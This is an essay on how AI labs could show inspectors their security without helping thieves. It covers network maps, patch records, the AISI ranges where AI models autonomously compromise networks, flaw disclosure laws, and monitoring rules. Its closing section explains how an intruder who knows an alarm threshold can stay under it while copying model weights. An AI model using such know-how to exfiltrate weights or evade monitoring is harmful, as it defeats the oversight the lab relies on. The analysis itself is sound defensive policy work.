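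But when one team at an intelligence service fails, it can write a report for the next team, so the service may learn as steadily as a community of hackers would. It can also probe the outer parts of the network with inexpensive tools and save its expensive ones for the inner parts. Swire himself warns that a defender facing a determined and competent adversary should assume the adversary knows about any flaw the defender knows about. So the lab shouldn't leave a flaw unfixed just because it thinks nobody else has noticed it.

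An inspection changes this calculation because it lets someone learn about the defences without attacking. An inspector who sees the covered pit learns, without risk, what a trespasser would learn by falling in. She may also see the hidden camera, which a trespasser might never discover. So the lab has most to lose by showing her the defences that an attack would not reveal.

Labs also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with theft. Swire predicted in a 2001 draft that powerful companies and government agencies would hide more than is good for society. His later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, examines security and competitive motives case by case. A lab that refuses to show its computing zone might be protecting the weights or a cheaper way to train models, and a verifying state would have trouble telling which.

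### Why arms control is rare

Rival states have had this difficulty with weapons for at least a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states spend so much on arms when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the state they are inspecting. For example, someone who checks that a military base contains no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look.

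Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. A deal survives only if the arming state expects to lose at least as much from getting caught as it could gain by cheating. For example, suppose a secret programme costs 0.5 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a weapon in a given period. If the weapon would be worth 30 more to the state than the punishment for cheating, the programme's expected value is 2.5. Suppose also that the deal offers the state 10 for complying, which it forfeits if the weapon appears or the other side detects the programme first. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the threat of losing the 10 is enough to deter cheating if monitoring has at least a one-in-six chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded.

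If spies and satellites would detect secret arming only one time in ten, the arming state has to open up before any deal can work. Inspectors might raise the chance to one in two. But in the model, opening up can shift the odds in a war toward the monitoring state. If the shift is large enough, the monitoring state does better by breaking the deal and using its advantage. No amount of openness then produces a deal that both sides will keep.

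Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could therefore never reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany was weak, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weakness. The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

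Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks would have less to object to if inspections could be thorough without being dangerous. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not scientific estimates, although both sides cared about inspections partly because they were opportunities to spy.

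Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. A monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley expects that if one state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival will become less certain about compliance and demand more access, which will make the first state's fear worse.

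*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives three criteria for judging whether a new technology will ease the problem: how well states can monitor each other without cooperation, whether they can show that they control the information they collect, and how the technology affects concealment. Lab security is hard to monitor without cooperation. A satellite can photograph a data centre's fence and power lines but not its patch levels or its staff's permissions, so a verifying state would need the lab's help. The trade-off doesn't always prevent agreement, however. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can make states uncertain enough to accept an agreement, and that some of them take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

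The trade-off may be harsher for lab security than for weapons. An inspector who counts missiles may not need to know how each silo is guarded, but much of the evidence that would satisfy an inspector checking a lab's security is also information a thief would want. Britain's position between the wars suggests that a verifying state also can't infer much from a lab's refusal to admit inspectors. A lab with poor security has a strong reason to refuse, because inspectors would find its weaknesses, but a lab with good security can also reasonably refuse because a rival might misuse what the inspectors saw.

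## How much does a map of the network help an intruder?

An inspector checking whether intruders can reach a lab's weights will probably ask for a network diagram on her first day. Hackers want such documents too, and in two large intrusions into American government networks they stole technical descriptions of the systems. Investigators later tried to work out how much the descriptions had helped the hackers.

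### The manuals at the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages personnel for the US federal government. In 2014 it also kept the files from background investigations, which covered people's jobs, finances, health and families. Hackers were in OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events*. Their activity over about the next 17 months is unknown, and a committee staffer said the government would probably never find out, as Nextgov reported in *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

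In March 2014 OPM learned that someone was taking data from its network. It watched the hacker for about two months to try to learn what he was after, then expelled him. During that time he copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness who had worked on the response told the House Oversight Committee that these would help an attacker because "it gives them more familiarity with how the systems are architected". The witness added that some might contain account names, machine names or network addresses.

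On 7 May 2014 a second intruder logged in to the network of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background investigations, and set up a foothold. OPM removed the first intruder on 27 May, in an operation called "the Big Bang", without knowing that the second was already inside, according to the Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out*. By late June the second intruder had reached the mainframe, the old central computer that stored the investigation files. He copied those files, which covered 21.5 million people, in July and August, then took personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM noticed the breach in April 2015.

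Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, said that the hackers had obtained a "roadmap" of the network and that the stolen documents gave them an advantage, according to Dark Reading (2016). His staff's report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), was more careful, concluding that the intrusions were "likely connected and possibly coordinated". The two groups used similar malicious software and methods, and the documents described the systems that the second group robbed. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but if the groups did not share what they stole, the documents played no part in the larger theft.

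The dates also limit how much the manuals could have helped the second group. Investigators traced its activity back to December 2013, three months before the first group took the documents, and it got in with a contractor's password. At most, the manuals helped it find its way from the contractor's account to the mainframe in May and June.

The hackers might have managed the theft without a map of OPM's network. Dark Reading reports that OPM required only 1 per cent of its users to log in with a card as well as a password, and that some of its systems were too old to support encryption. Chaffetz said that OPM could have detected the theft if it had logged activity on its network. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, rejected the Republican staff's conclusions and pointed to a well-planned campaign that had also breached several contractors. By his account, the hackers could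 have learned about OPM's systems from more than one place.

But the age of OPM's equipment may have made the manuals more useful. Donna Seymour, then its chief information officer, suggested to Congress in April 2015 that antiquated technology might have helped OPM slightly, though the thief had left the mainframe with the files eight months earlier. Hackers who have spent their careers on modern software may well be slow on a decades-old mainframe, and a manual would remove that difficulty.

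### Salt Typhoon's configuration files

Better evidence comes from Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into several large American telephone companies. Analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security described its other thefts in a memo dated 11 June 2025. The transparency group Property of the People requested the memo under freedom of information law, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a 'serious escalation,' experts warn*. The memo summarises Pentagon findings, so some news outlets call it a Pentagon report.

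In 2023 and 2024 Salt Typhoon stole 1,462 network configuration files from about 70 government bodies and infrastructure operators in 12 sectors, including energy and water, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked US National Guard*. These files contain the settings that determine which networks a device, such as a router, connects and what traffic it lets through. With enough of them, an engineer could draw a network diagram that might be more accurate than the official one.

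The analysts linked one of these thefts to a later intrusion. At least one file that Salt Typhoon took between January and March 2024 "later informed their compromise of a vulnerable device" at another government agency, according to the memo as quoted by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. This is a firmer link than the House committee could make at OPM, because it ties a particular file to a particular break-in. But "informed" could mean that the file contained a password, or only that it revealed the device's existence. The device was also already vulnerable, and a file that leads an intruder to a vulnerable device is useful only until someone fixes the device.

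Only one use of the 1,462 files the hackers took is known, but victims seldom discover what an intruder read beforehand, so the true number could be much higher. The number of files taken is weak evidence that they help intruders, because configuration files are small and easy to copy, and an intelligence service may take them all in case a few turn out to be useful.

Between March and December 2024, Salt Typhoon also broke into the network of one state's Army National Guard. It stole network diagrams, a map of sites around the state, administrators' credentials and personal details of service members, and collected the unit's data traffic with its counterparts in every other state. The analysts warned that the credentials and diagrams could help the group break into those other units. This was a forecast, and it doesn't distinguish how much the diagrams would help from how much the credentials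 would. An intruder who has an administrator's password and can find the machine doesn't need a diagram to get in, but a diagram without a password only shows him where the machine is.

Salt Typhoon first got into its victims' networks through already publicly known flaws in edge devices that anyone on the internet could reach, so it didn't need a stolen map for that step either.

### What a map saves

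Once inside, an intruder can map the network himself by exploring it. A stolen map saves him time and mistakes, and it lets him touch fewer machines, which lowers his chance of being detected. How much this helps depends on how well the lab monitors its network.

Suppose an intruder is inside a lab's network of 200 machines, one of which holds the weights. He can open any machine, but each one he opens has probability p of setting off an alarm that ends the operation. With a map, he goes straight to the right machine and succeeds with probability 1 − p. Without one, he tries the machines in random order. If the right machine is the kth he tries, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)^k, so his overall chance is the average of this for every k from 1 to 200.

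| Chance of an alarm per machine touched | Intruder's chance without a map | Intruder's chance with a map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 43% | 99% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 90% |

In a network that hardly anyone watches, the map adds 9 percentage points to the intruder's chances. OPM's network was probably close to this in 2014, which is another reason to doubt that the manuals decided the outcome. In the best-watched network, the map adds more than 85 points. So a lab that improves its monitoring also makes its network diagram more useful to an intruder, at least until it adds other barriers between the intruder and the weights.

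The example exaggerates how much an intruder would struggle without a map. Nobody searches a network at random, because machines have revealing names and a storage server that feeds thousands of chips is hard to overlook. The example also assumes that the intruder can open the right machine once he finds it. If the machine needs a key he lacks, his chance is zero in every row of the table, with or without a map. And if his map is old and the lab has since moved the weights, he will touch machines he had no reason to touch.

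### Letting an AI explore

A map is also valuable because it saves labour. Human experts' time is scarce, even in a large intelligence service, but AI systems can now do much of the exploring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to see how far a model can get in them by itself.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) breaks the attack into 32 steps, including reconnaissance, so the model has to work out the network's layout itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

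In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

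Exploring the network is also cheap. A full-length run cost about $85 with two slightly older Anthropic models, neither of which could finish. Open-weight models cost less, and anyone can download and run them without supervision. AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, got about as far through the network as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, for an estimated $46 a run.

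These results are limited because AISI had put weaknesses in The Last Ones for the models to find, and nobody was defending it. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, management and research, and AISI deliberately left no route through it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

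Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range in results that AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI gave them only the objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

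An attacker who can get this for $168 has much less need to steal a diagram to save time. But the test was easier than AISI intended. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise". The network was small, and some of its usual protections were off for technical reasons. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

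AISI has shown that AI models can explore well in the conditions in the table's top row, where mistakes have almost no consequences. Its experiment on its own computers provides a little evidence about the lower rows. For two weeks, its engineers used several AI models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of their research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. In one approach, a model read the source code that AISI uses to build the platform, which is about as detailed a map as anyone could have. In another, a model with an ordinary researcher's access explored the running system.

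The model that read the code reported the most serious problems, but many were harmless or impossible to exploit, often because of a protection elsewhere that it had not checked. The model that explored the platform found a real route to other researchers' data. AISI reported in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* that the route had five steps and cost under £150 to find. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the model's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. This was one exercise on one platform, and AISI was trying to fix its own mistakes rather than measure how much a document helps an intruder. Still, the result fits the idea that an intruder learns more from exploring than from reading, but that exploring carries a greater risk of being noticed if the owner has good monitoring.

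AI could also make stolen maps more useful. Somebody at an intelligence service once had to read 1,462 configuration files to find the interesting ones, and a model can do this overnight. If the map were good enough to build a copy of the network, a model could also rehearse the attack there. At $168 a run, a hundred rehearsals would cost $16,800. Building the copy would be the expensive part, and the rehearsals would omit any detail missing from the map. But if the model found a route that worked on the copy, it could follow the same route through the real network with few wrong turns, an advantage it couldn't get by exploring a well-monitored lab from the inside.

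AI has therefore made secrecy about the network's layout less valuable to a lab with poor monitoring, since an intruder can easily map the network himself, but it may have made secrecy more valuable to a lab with good monitoring. A verifying state would presumably want every lab to have good monitoring, but well-monitored labs have the most to lose by showing it their network diagrams.

### Which facts about a lab's layout last

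A thief at an AI lab most needs to know where the weights are stored and which routes lead out of the building. Other facts about the layout mainly help him get from the weights to those routes.

The lab can change some of these facts quickly. It can rename machines and give them new addresses, probably in days, although finding the programs that still use the old ones will take weeks. It can also move the weights, since copying a 2-terabyte model to another server takes about 27 minutes over an internal link of 10 gigabits a second. But the weights have to be close to the chips that run the model, and a lab keeps those chips in only a few buildings. A thief who knows which storage servers send data to those chips doesn't need to know which server holds the weights this week. A new model doesn't make his map obsolete either, if the lab stores it in the same place as the last one.

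The connections between the zones of a network last longer, because people's daily work depends on them. In June 2014, for example, OPM awarded a contract to rebuild its infrastructure, partly in response to the breach it had discovered in March, according to the House Oversight Committee. Within about two months of the award, the second intruder had stolen the mainframe's data. In April 2015 the contractor was still working on the first phase. An AI lab has more money than OPM had, but RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, labs would have to start investing immediately to secure their weights in time.

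The routes out of the building stay unchanged longest where they depend on buried cables. The lab can accept the risk of revealing exits covered by its cap on outgoing data. A thief gains far more from learning about an exit the lab has forgotten, such as a maintenance link that a supplier installed and nobody removed. The lab's official diagram won't show that link, because the engineers who drew it didn't know about it. The configuration files will, so an inspector who receives them instead of the diagram may have a better map than the lab's own staff.

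## How dangerous is it to reveal which flaws are not yet fixed?

A thief may prefer a current list of a lab's unfixed flaws to a diagram of its network, because the list shows which machines he can break into and how. But the list starts to go out of date within days, while the diagram may stay accurate for months.

### The gap before installation

A software flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, and it may go unnoticed for years. A friendly researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker in private, so that the maker can write a fix, or patch. According to Anthropic, which reports flaws that its AI models find, the researcher by convention publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch comes out if the maker finishes early. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, known as a CVE number.

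A patch protects nobody until the software's users install it. Once it is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Meanwhile, careful users delay installing the patch while they test whether it breaks anything, and a lab may not want to restart a thousand machines during a training run.

The lab's patch record shows which machines have not yet been patched. A thief with a copy can look up the flaw, write or buy an exploit for it, and go straight to a server where it will work. Once the lab patches that server, its entry in the thief's copy is useless.

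The record also names the products and versions that the lab runs, and that information stays useful for longer. A thief with a zero-day in a certain brand of firewall can check whether the lab uses that brand before he risks using the zero-day. This helps him even if the lab has installed every available patch.

Most organisations take weeks to install a patch. For its 2026 report on data breaches, the American telephone company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that they took a median of 43 days to install a patch fully, up from 32 a year earlier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on that list, down from 38 per cent the year before.

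The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs to security flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, and that about 9 per cent had no prospect of being fixed soon. It gives a median repair time of nine days, which probably differs from Verizon's median because Verizon waits for an organisation to fix its last machine, while Qualys counts each machine separately. A lab that keeps to RAND's seven-day limit for critical fixes at SL3 would do far better than most. But a thief who got its patch record would look for the exceptions, such as an old controller that nobody dares to restart.

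### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Published figures for how soon attackers exploit a flaw range from minus 7 days to 80 days. The lowest is from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can lower such an average considerably.

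*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) measured the time between a flaw's CVE publication and the first evidence that someone had exploited it. The median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23 per cent of the flaws by the day of publication, so prompt patching could not have protected the first victims of those flaws. The security firm Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median time for flaws to reach CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.

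All of these figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the CVEs published in that time. Most entries in a lab's patch record would therefore not interest an ordinary criminal. A state that badly wants the weights could still write an exploit for a flaw that criminals have ignored.

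*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares real attacks on flaws whose finders published everything with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made an early first attack more likely, and the attacks then spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total volume of attacks didn't change, but earlier attacks do more harm because fewer users have installed the patch.

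The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. Full disclosure also tells every attacker about a flaw in a product with many owners, whereas an inspector would learn about flaws in one lab. But the effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, which suggests that attackers choose moments when defenders are overworked. That finding does apply to labs, so a lab that shows a rival its current backlog of unfixed flaws may also be showing it when to attack.

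### The SharePoint attacks

Microsoft has long given some security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protection for their customers. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) sends the first details two weeks before the monthly patches, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Some partners also received "proof of concept" code, which shows a flaw is real by exploiting it. At least a dozen of the partners were Chinese.

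In May 2025 researchers discovered a serious flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attackers began exploiting SharePoint servers on 7 July. Microsoft released patches the next day, but the attackers' method got around them.

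The attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, but criminals also exploited the flaws. Mandiant found that at least two groups exploited them before working patches came out in late July, and at least three did so afterwards. It also found that one group used the flaws to install ransomware.

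Dustin Childs, who follows threats for the security company Trend Micro, suspected a leak from the early-warning programme. "A leak happened here somewhere," he told The Register, as quoted by Slashdot. The dates support him, because the patch wasn't out yet and so the attackers can't have learned about the flaw by studying it. A leak of the first notice to partners would have given the attackers 13 days to prepare.

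Nobody has publicly shown that there was a leak. The flaw had existed for some time, so the attackers might have found it themselves or heard of it from someone outside the programme. If a partner did leak it, that partner could have been in any country. Microsoft investigated but did not publish its findings, and its spokesman David Cuddy said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the suspected leaks or Microsoft's response.

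Microsoft had suspected its partners of leaks before. In 2012 it accused Hangzhou DPtech, a Chinese network security company, of breaking a confidentiality agreement and exposing a major flaw in Windows. In 2021 it suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking flaws in Exchange, its email server, before a worldwide hacking campaign. China's foreign ministry said at the time of the Exchange hacks that the country "resolutely opposes any form of online attacks or infiltration", according to Windows Central.

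This time Microsoft acted without waiting for proof and stopped sending proof-of-concept code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those firms now get a general written description when the patch comes out. They no longer get a head start, but they can still learn something about the flaw while Microsoft's customers are installing the patch. Microsoft also confirmed that it had closed its centres in China where officials could read its source code to check for back doors. Nobody had visited one since 2019.

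A lab can apply Microsoft's test to a verifying state by checking whether that state's law requires its inspectors to pass on what they see, even though the lab cannot know whether they will leak it.

### Compulsory reporting in China and Europe

Since 2021, China has required companies that do business there to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a patch exists. The rule also covers flaws in products the companies use. If a verifying state hired a Chinese security firm to help with an inspection, the firm might therefore have to report any flaw it noticed in the lab's commercial software.

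In *Sleight of hand*, written for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go. The ministry passes them to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. The organisations with access to that database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service; a military contractor with links to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem; and a university centre that studies both attack and defence. Cary and Del Rosso think these organisations would be negligent not to use the reports for hacking.

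They offer some evidence that this happens. Microsoft saw Chinese state groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and named the rule as a likely cause. The emergency team also published only ten flaws in industrial control systems in its database in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, which suggests that it was receiving reports without publishing them.

The evidence is indirect. Only Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number can log in to the ministry's platform, so Cary and Del Rosso could not see inside it. They inferred who has access by reading published rules and membership lists, and they did not trace any particular flaw from the platform to an attack. They acknowledge that less than a year of data on zero-days is too little to establish a trend. The drop in publications may also have an innocent explanation, since the database's managers were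 probably waiting for patches before publishing. Meanwhile, security companies with access to the reports could have used them to detect attacks.

Chinese intelligence also learns of flaws from companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that 151 of them must together report at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones, to a database that the Ministry of State Security runs. A service that already knows of that many flaws would gain more from a record of which products an AI lab uses than from hearing about one more flaw.

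The European Union also has a reporting duty, but a narrower one. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents, and to report a flaw when they have reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a zero-day nobody has exploited does not trigger the duty.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
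|---|---|---|
| Flaws that companies must report | All that they discover | Those that attackers are exploiting |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who gets the report | Industry ministry, then the police ministry and national emergency team | One national response team, then the teams of other countries where the product is on sale, and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The first European report need only list the member states where the manufacturer knows the product is available. Within 72 hours the manufacturer must add general information about the product and an initial assessment, and it must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In exceptional circumstances the manufacturer can limit what the EU's agency sees at first, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).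 ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) states that the response team may also delay passing the report on.

When the law was still a draft, 56 experts from organisations including Google and Trend Micro asked the EU to reconsider, according to EFF, an American digital rights group that signed their letter. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warned that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unfixed flaws, which they could use for spying and thieves could steal. The experts wanted a ban on offensive use. They also wanted manufacturers to report a flaw only after a fix was public, and within 72 hours of that, but the EU kept its 24-hour deadline.

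It is too early to know who was right. The EU's approach has the advantage that every flaw in the database is already known to at least one attacker. But one attacker quietly using a flaw against three companies does much less damage than fifty using it against everyone. The experts also argued that a skilled person who hears that a flaw exists can often find it without further details, and AI has since made such skill much easier to obtain.

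### When AI finds flaws in bulk

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let companies use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. This is the model that took over AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source programs. By May it had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity, according to Techzine. Outside security firms checked 1,752 findings and judged 90.6 per cent of them real.

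The programs' maintainers could not keep up. In May they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. About five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic has since sped up its reporting, and its public dashboard for 2 November shows 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). As far as Anthropic knows, maintainers have patched 629 of them, or about one in eight.

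Anthropic's files describe thousands of unfixed flaws in software that the rest of the world uses, probably including other AI labs. A visiting inspector might come across these files, which are more dangerous than the company's own patch record.

Outsiders disagree about how much the project has achieved. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found something "fishy" in the low number of patches and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity counted 1,061 flaws that friendly researchers had found with AI and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that, so far, the best models are more likely to help defenders than attackers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of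 AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

Garrity's count can't include a flaw that an intelligence service found with its own AI model and used without getting caught. He also points out that exploitation often comes to light long after a flaw is published. Still, the public data do not yet show that AI has made attackers much faster. The median time to exploitation fell by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year since 2024. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine notes, so they can't show the effect of models released in 2026.

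More patches could be a problem even if attackers get no faster. The number of flaws open at any moment equals the number that arrive each day times the average number of days each stays open. Suppose a lab's software gets ten critical patches a week, and the lab takes a week on average to install each one. The lab then has about ten critical flaws open at any time. If AI raises the number of patches to 30 a week, the lab has to cut its average to about 2.3 days to keep the number of open flaws at ten.

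Between 2022 and 2025, cases of known exploited flaws among Qualys's customers grew 7.7-fold. The median repair time did not get longer, but the number of cases still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million. Garrity reports that CISA now recommends patching the riskiest flaws within three days, so RAND's 2024 limit of seven days for SL3 already looks slow.

Some developers have responded by hiding their code. In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed the source code of its main program after five years as open source. According to FOSS Force, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet announced that "Open source is dead" because AI had become so good at finding flaws in published code. He said the company couldn't risk its customers' data and would open the code again if the situation changed. The old code is still available as Cal.diy, according to It's FOSS's *Cal.com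 Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software*. Attackers can still search it for flaws that the two versions share.

Critics replied that defenders can use the same tools. A commenter on Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) told Cal.com to use AI to secure its software instead of fearing it. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, a public conversation with Cal.com's chief executive, apenwarr (2026) argued that AI also finds and fixes bugs in open-source programs, and that reviewing all the fixes may soon be the hard part. A company that hides its code makes it harder for attackers to find flaws, but it also loses the help of strangers and must pay for the search itself.

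Most AI labs keep their own code secret, but a thief can use an AI model to search for flaws in the open-source and commercial software they run. If open-weight models stay as close behind the best closed ones as AISI estimated, attackers can download a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026. A lab then gains less by hiding flaws in common software and more by hiding which versions it runs and on which machines, since a thief can't learn that from the code.

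### Figures that name no flaw

A verifying state mainly needs to know whether a lab fixes its flaws quickly, and it can learn that from statistics. The most obvious statistic, the average time to install a patch, can mislead. Suppose a lab installs a patch on 990 machines in two days and on the last ten in 200 days. The average is just under four days, even though ten machines stayed unpatched for more than six months. A better measure is the share of machines still unpatched after 7, 28 and 90 days. Verizon now reports repairs this way.

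In this example, the inspector would learn that 1 per cent of the machines were still open after 90 days. A thief who saw the same figure would know that ten weak machines existed but not where they were. If he tried machines at random, and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, he would have about an 8 per cent chance of breaking into a weak one before the alarm sounded. With a list of the ten, his chance would be 90 per cent. The statistics still carry some risk, because poor figures would show a rival that the lab is an easy target.

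The lab could also release the details of each flaw after repairing it. Anthropic does something similar on its dashboard, publishing details once the disclosure period has ended. The 56 experts wanted companies to wait until a patch was available, but a lab should wait until it has installed the patch on every affected machine. It should also leave out the machines' names, because if the same storage controller were repeatedly the last to get a patch, a thief would try it first the next time.

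A flaw the lab never repairs would never appear in these releases, so the lab could also report how many flaws are open and how long each has been open, without describing them. If it reported 12 open flaws in January and had released the details of 11 of them by June, the inspector would know that one was still open. She could then ask why the repair was taking so long without asking where the flaw was.

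## Does it matter if an attacker knows what is watched, and by whom?

Disclosure weakens monitoring more than it weakens patching. An intruder who reads a server's patch record can't reopen the flaws the lab has fixed. But an alarm only alerts an analyst or a guard, and only if the intruder does something that sets it off. If he knows what that is, he can often avoid doing it.

This is why Swire thought it was worth hiding a camera but not a high wall. Uncertainty also hampers intruders who never trip an alarm. An intruder who doesn't know what the lab watches has to assume that any step could give him away, so he works slowly, avoids tools that are easier to detect, and may stay off a route that nobody was watching.

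A lab reveals almost nothing by admitting that it has monitoring. Any competent intruder already assumes it does, and RAND's published measures include a log of who opened the weights even at SL1, the lowest security level.

An attacker learns more if the lab reveals what kinds of activity it looks for. Suppose software raises an alarm whenever an account sends more than 10 gigabytes out of the network in a day. An attacker who knows the rule can send 9 gigabytes a day and copy a 2-terabyte model in 223 days, or in just over three weeks if he can compress the files to a tenth of their size. The lab can fix this by adding a second alarm at 10 gigabytes a month. Even the compressed files would then take him 20 months to copy, so knowing the rules would hardly help him.

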